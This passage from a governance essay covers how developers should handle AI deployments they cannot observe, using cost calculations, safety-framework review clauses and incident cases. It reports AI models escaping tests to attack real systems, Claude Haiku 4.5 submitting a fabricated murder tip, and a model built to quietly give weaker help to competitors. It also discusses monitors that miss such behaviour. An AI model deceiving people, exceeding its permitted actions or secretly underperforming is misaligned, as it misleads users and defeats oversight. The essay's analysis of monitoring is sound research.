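All these defaults have to work without the developer, which can't reach the network. The navy must put them in its own procedures, or the software must contain a timer. A secret timer would be the kind of hidden function that the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic, so the two sides should agree on it openly and let a named officer postpone it for, say, 30 days. If the officer asked for more time, the developer would at least learn that somebody was still there.

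### Carrying on, tightening or withdrawing

Continuing the deployment when no evidence arrives is reasonable if the developer can check the plan's assumptions elsewhere, or if failures would do little harm and be quick to repair. Silence is also normal on a classified network, and an operator would soon stop cooperating with a plan that treated every month without reports as an emergency. But if the deployment continues regardless, an operator that prefers not to discuss its use of the model can keep the model by not replying, and practical drift can continue unnoticed.

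Tightening restrictions keeps most of the benefit and is easy to reverse. The extra check should address the assumption that has expired, since a general increase in caution may only produce more refusals at the wrong moment, which was Judge Katsas's worry about Claude. If every six months without evidence adds another restriction, engineers may give up on the tool or find a way around it, so the plan should set out the order of the steps and what evidence would reverse them.

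Withdrawal makes sense when a failure could kill people and the old way of working is still available. In their slides, Denney and colleagues advise operators to stop a system when its estimated risk rises above the safety target. The threat of withdrawal also gives an operator a strong reason to answer, though perhaps only by filling in a form to report that all is well. Withdrawal may be very disruptive if nobody remembers how to work without the model. At the dockyard, a simple precaution would be for every engineer to write one order a week unaided.

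A rough calculation can help to choose. Suppose that if an assumption has failed, carrying on for another six months will cause $1 million of damage. Tightening costs $20,000 and prevents 80% of the damage, while withdrawal costs $150,000 and prevents all of it. If *q* is the probability that the assumption has failed, the expected costs are:

- carrying on: $1,000,000 × *q*
- tightening: $20,000 + $200,000 × *q*
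- withdrawing: $150,000

Tightening is cheapest when *q* is between 2.5% and 65%. The planner can't calculate *q* from silence, but will often be fairly sure it lies in a range that wide. If the possible damage is $10 million instead, tightening is cheapest only between 0.25% and 6.5%, and withdrawal is cheapest above that.

Tightening is therefore a good general default for assumptions that nobody can check. But withdrawal should be the default when failure would be catastrophic, or when the operator is running a version with a known dangerous fault and hasn't confirmed the repair.

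### Review clauses at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies' safety frameworks all allow for revision, but on different timetables. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic describes the policy as a living document, and it requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and the safeguards against it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives the interval between reports as three to six months. A revision to the policy in May refined the rules for updates between reports when the risk from a single model changes.

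In a log of its policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that one set of tests in the policy's first year missed the three-month limit by three days. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That was sensible for models it could test at any time, but for a model on a closed network, doubling the interval could double the time that a false assumption goes unnoticed.

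The log also shows a framework helping to produce evidence. One of Anthropic's published safety goals was to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the report was complete, and in June it began requiring 30-day data retention for its strongest models.

OpenAI links much of its review to releases. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI publishes its findings under that framework with each frontier model, and its Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Events can also prompt changes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the break-in at Hugging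 Face and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model as reasons to strengthen its safeguards more urgently.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise to update its framework at least once a year, or sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. Evidence from use can also prompt changes to safety cases and safeguards, which "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The paper praises this clause but recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary.

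*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on a review of the argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers write that a safety case for a system in operation should specify which events reopen it, how operational data reach it, and the model version, setting and capability limits outside which it no longer holds.

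None of these clauses determines what happens to a model whose developer receives no information about its use. Anthropic issues reports on a fixed schedule, but it would have to write any report on Claude Gov without the model's prompts and risk scores. OpenAI's new releases can leave an old model on a closed network unaffected, and DeepMind can't apply its monitoring clause if it has nothing to monitor. Any of the three companies could add a list of the deployments it can't observe, with an expiry date for each safety case and a default that the operator has already accepted.

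## How much access does a developer need?

Once a developer has listed the deployments it can't observe, it can estimate how much a given kind of access would improve its decisions before asking operators for it. If the developer asked every operator for full records, most would refuse, and many of the records wouldn't change anything it does.

### What evidence is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much a signal could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. Expected loss is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If *L*(*a*, *θ*) is the cost of taking action *a* when the true situation is *θ*, the value of a signal *S* is

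*V*(*S*) = minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ E[*L*(*a*, *θ*) | *S*]]

The first term is the expected cost of the best choice without the signal. The second is the expected cost when the planner sees the signal before choosing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that serious misuse is common among customers whose prompts it can't see. If misuse is common and the developer does nothing, the harm will cost $100 million. Restricting the model for these customers would prevent the harm but cost $20 million in lost work, whether or not misuse is common. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which organisations without enough evidence either accept unmeasured risks or give up unmeasured benefits.

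Without data, the developer should restrict the model at a cost of $20 million, because ignoring the problem has an expected cost of $30 million. If the developer knew whether misuse was common, it would restrict the model only in that case, at an expected cost of $6 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth $14 million.

Now suppose the developer gets a monitor that catches half of the cases in which misuse is common and never gives a false alarm. The monitor lowers the expected cost from $20 million to $18 million, so it is worth $2 million, much less than half the $14 million value of perfect knowledge.

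| What happens | Chance | Developer's best response | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse is common and the monitor raises an alarm | 15% | Restrict | $3 million |
| Misuse is common and the monitor stays silent | 15% | Carry on | $15 million |
| Misuse is rare and the monitor stays silent | 70% | Carry on | $0 |

The monitor is worth so little because it catches only half of cases, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that misuse is rare. If there is no alert, the chance that misuse is common falls from 30% to about 18%, just below the 20% above which restricting the model is cheaper. The developer therefore leaves the model unrestricted, but at nearly the same expected cost as restricting it. A monitor that caught only 40% of cases would be worth nothing, since the developer would restrict the model whatever the monitor showed. One that caught 75% would be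 worth $8 million, four times as much as the current one.

Radner and Stiglitz described this effect in 1984. They showed that a very small amount of information can be worth nothing, so useful information must bring increasing returns over some range, as Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that this happens because a little information usually leaves a person's beliefs in the range where the same action is best. He also shows that information chosen to suit the decision is valuable even in small amounts.

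In the example, the developer will restrict the model unless it finds evidence that a restriction is unnecessary, so it should look for that evidence. An inspector might, for instance, confirm that the customers' software can open only documents on an approved list. Suppose an inspection never clears the customers when misuse is common, and clears them only half the time when misuse is rare. It saves $20 million in 35% of cases, so it is worth $7 million, more than three times the value of the monitor.

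The value of the monitor that catches half of cases also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. The table gives the expected cost in millions of dollars.

| Chance that misuse is common | No data | Monitor that catches half | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 30% | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The monitor is most useful at 20%, where the developer is undecided between ignoring the problem and restricting the model. At 50% it is useless, because the developer would restrict the model even if the monitor raised no alarm. It is also useless at 30% if ignoring common misuse would cost $200 million. A developer that fears a catastrophe therefore gains little from a weak monitor and needs either much better evidence or permanent safeguards.

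These figures suit a planner who cares only about average cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that people who are sensitive to risk need other measures, such as the most they should pay for the information. The probabilities are also guesses, but a planner can try several values and see whether the answer changes.

The evidence also has to be relevant to the developer's decision. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) treats the value of perfect information as only an upper limit and considers what a specific trial could show. A trial that records a tool's errors but not its benefits is no help to someone deciding whether the benefits justify expanding the tool's use. Similarly, thumbs-up ratings would do little to help a developer decide whether to restrict misuse.

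### A ladder of access

Access can be divided into levels, from no information to full records. Each higher level lets the developer answer more planning questions, but also exposes more of what the operator and its users are doing.

| Access | Planning questions it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What can the model do in the developer's own tests? | Whether anyone uses it, and for what |
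| Counts | Is use growing? Has the operator installed a fix? Are its safeguards switched on? | What people ask for |
| Classifier scores | Are known kinds of misuse becoming more common? Did a new safeguard reduce them? | How many flags are correct, and what the classifier misses |
| Cases reviewed by the operator | What share of flags are false alarms? Which safeguard failed? | Misuse that nobody flagged, or that the operator hides |
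| Samples read by approved developer staff | What are people doing that the plan didn't expect? What does the classifier miss? | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |
| Full records | Has a newly discovered problem happened before? What led to a particular incident? | Facts outside the records, and problems nobody looks for |

Developers often lack even usage counts. Ziosi and colleagues write that data on where and how organisations use models are limited, and that researchers often piece them together from surveys, public registries and companies' voluntary reports. Stein and colleagues think a survey may be enough to count a system's users.

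Customer-held monitoring data, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems for businesses, gives a developer roughly the first four rungs. The fifth requires someone at the developer to read a small amount of text. If approved staff read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and found no serious misuse, they could be fairly confident that it occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours. The sample must include conversations that no classifier flagged.

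Full records let a developer search past activity for a problem it has only just recognised. After discovering that its models had attacked real systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for other cases in which a model had reached the open internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents Anthropic identified occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, a pattern nobody could have discovered from a count.

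Even full records of prompts and answers may not explain an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that an agent also contains filters and other software, whose inputs and outputs can help show what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need to know about permission changes, decisions to alter safeguards and the people who approved them. At the waterworks, full records of the model's prompts and answers would show that it had ranked the alarm last, but not why staff took a day to reach it.

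### Earlier detection and better plans

The most direct evidence that limited access delays repairs comes from Anthropic. On August 5, 2025, a fault began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Users complained that month, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company at first couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic had found and fixed the fault by September 4. By then two more faults had appeared, and the first had affected 16% of requests to the model in its worst hour.

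Anthropic says that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to see to find the bugs. That supports the case for more access, but the company put more blame on tests that missed the problem and on its failure to connect the complaints with its own changes. One of the bugs inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Software can detect that without anyone reading a conversation, and Anthropic has since added such a check.

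More access can also improve a plan before anything goes wrong. Stein and colleagues give the example of a few AI systems that screen job applications for many companies. If one system is biased against an applicant, that person may be rejected everywhere, yet each employer sees only its own rejection. A developer that knew how many employers used its model to screen applications could test it for bias more thoroughly, and it would need only usage totals by purpose, not the applications themselves.

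A developer may also want access because it doubts that operators will check the model's work. Axon, which sells a tool that drafts police reports from body camera recordings, offered two features to make officers read the drafts. One inserted obvious errors, and the other required a minimum amount of editing. *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (Mother Jones, 2025) reports, based on public records, that departments almost uniformly turned such features off. A safety plan that relied on officers' review would have been badly wrong. A monthly count of departments with each feature switched on would have exposed the problem without anyone outside the police having to read a report.

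In all three cases, developers could have learned much of what they needed with lower levels of access. The argument for reading text is strongest when planners don't know what to count.

### Privacy, command and power

Stein and colleagues note that people expect their AI use to be private, so they may put personal details in their prompts. Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

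A developer that can see wrongdoing may come under pressure to report it. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* predicts that once people know an AI can inform the police, police and lawmakers will insist that it do so. O'Reilly recalls that during an internship at Bell Labs in 1977, a colleague worked out how to count the money callers had put into pay phones for calls that didn't go through. The manager told everyone never to mention it, because regulators might make phone companies pay that money to the state. The essay is about models that contact the police themselves, but stored conversations could create the same pressure. The story also weakens the case for a developer avoiding such knowledge, because the manager's ignorance would have protected the phone company rather than the callers.

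On a military network, the main objection to developer access is about who controls operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, objected to a supplier having a role in approving them. A company that watched an operation live would learn military secrets and might be tempted to interfere, even though it doesn't answer to voters for the result. This is a good argument against live access, but a much weaker one against sharing monthly totals that a security officer has approved or letting cleared staff read a sample afterwards.

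Stored records also attract thieves, and a developer's contractors may have weaker security than the developer does. Fortune (2026) reported in April that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had stolen from another company to guess where the model was. They did not reach customers' conversations, but the same kind of access could expose those too. A developer can reduce the possible damage by copying fewer conversations. If it copies 3,000 of an operator's million conversations, a thief who breaks into the developer's storage gets only those 3,000.

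Watching customers also gives a developer power over them, which it may use for purposes other than safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would deliberately give weaker help to people building competing AI models, without telling them. According to Fortune (2026), critics said this undermined the basic expectation that a tool will either do what a user asks or show that it won't. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. He believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

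Anthropic argued that its terms already banned this use and that enforcing the ban through its safeguards would avoid helping the people most willing to break the terms. Still, the company was judging requests from its potential competitors and hiding the result from them. No employee had to read a prompt, so limiting only what staff may read would not have prevented this. A contract would also have to specify what the developer may use its monitoring for and require the developer to tell customers when it restricts an answer.

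These objections are a good reason to start with a low level of access and require the developer to name the decision that a higher level would change. For most business customers, counts, reviewed cases and a small random sample seem enough. On a classified network, counts and summaries approved for release would be a large improvement. If the developer later discovers a danger that these can't measure, it can ask for access to more text for a limited time.

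### A false tip in Philadelphia

Full records are easiest to justify when a developer is also the operator, because there is no customer to object. Anthropic was in that position on July 18, 2026, when it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude filled in the form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page hadn't described a suspect.

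CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and stopped the automated process that had produced it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, so it did little harm.

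Anthropic had the transcript and the police had the tip for more than two months, but neither organisation noticed. The police found the tip in the website's records once they knew to look, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports.

Anthropic was reviewing transcripts during that time. On July 23, five days after the tip, it began to examine its cybersecurity tests and found attacks on real systems dating back to April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic then ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models, looking for models that had escaped their test environments or exploited a faulty setup. Those monitors would probably have missed Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale and had been given web access on purpose. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal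 information but not submitting forms, so a monitor that only checked whether Claude followed its instructions might have found nothing wrong.

In the earlier example, such delays could remove most of the value of full records. Suppose the records would let a diligent team catch 90% of cases in which misuse is common, making them worth $11.6 million. If the team reads them in time only half as often as it should, it catches 45% of cases, and the value falls to $0.8 million. Nearly half of that loss occurs because the developer treats unread records as reassuring. If it knew which records nobody had read and restricted the model in those cases, the value would be $5.8 million.

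Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new controls blocked all the known cases when the company reran them. That is a useful check, but a better test would use cases Anthropic didn't already know about. The company expects to disclose more cases as it scans further transcripts.

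In another case, Anthropic was entitled to records but didn't collect them. For about eleven months from May 2025, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. If Anthropic had sent one forbidden test request through the platforms each week and checked whether the filter blocked it, it would probably have found the fault within days.
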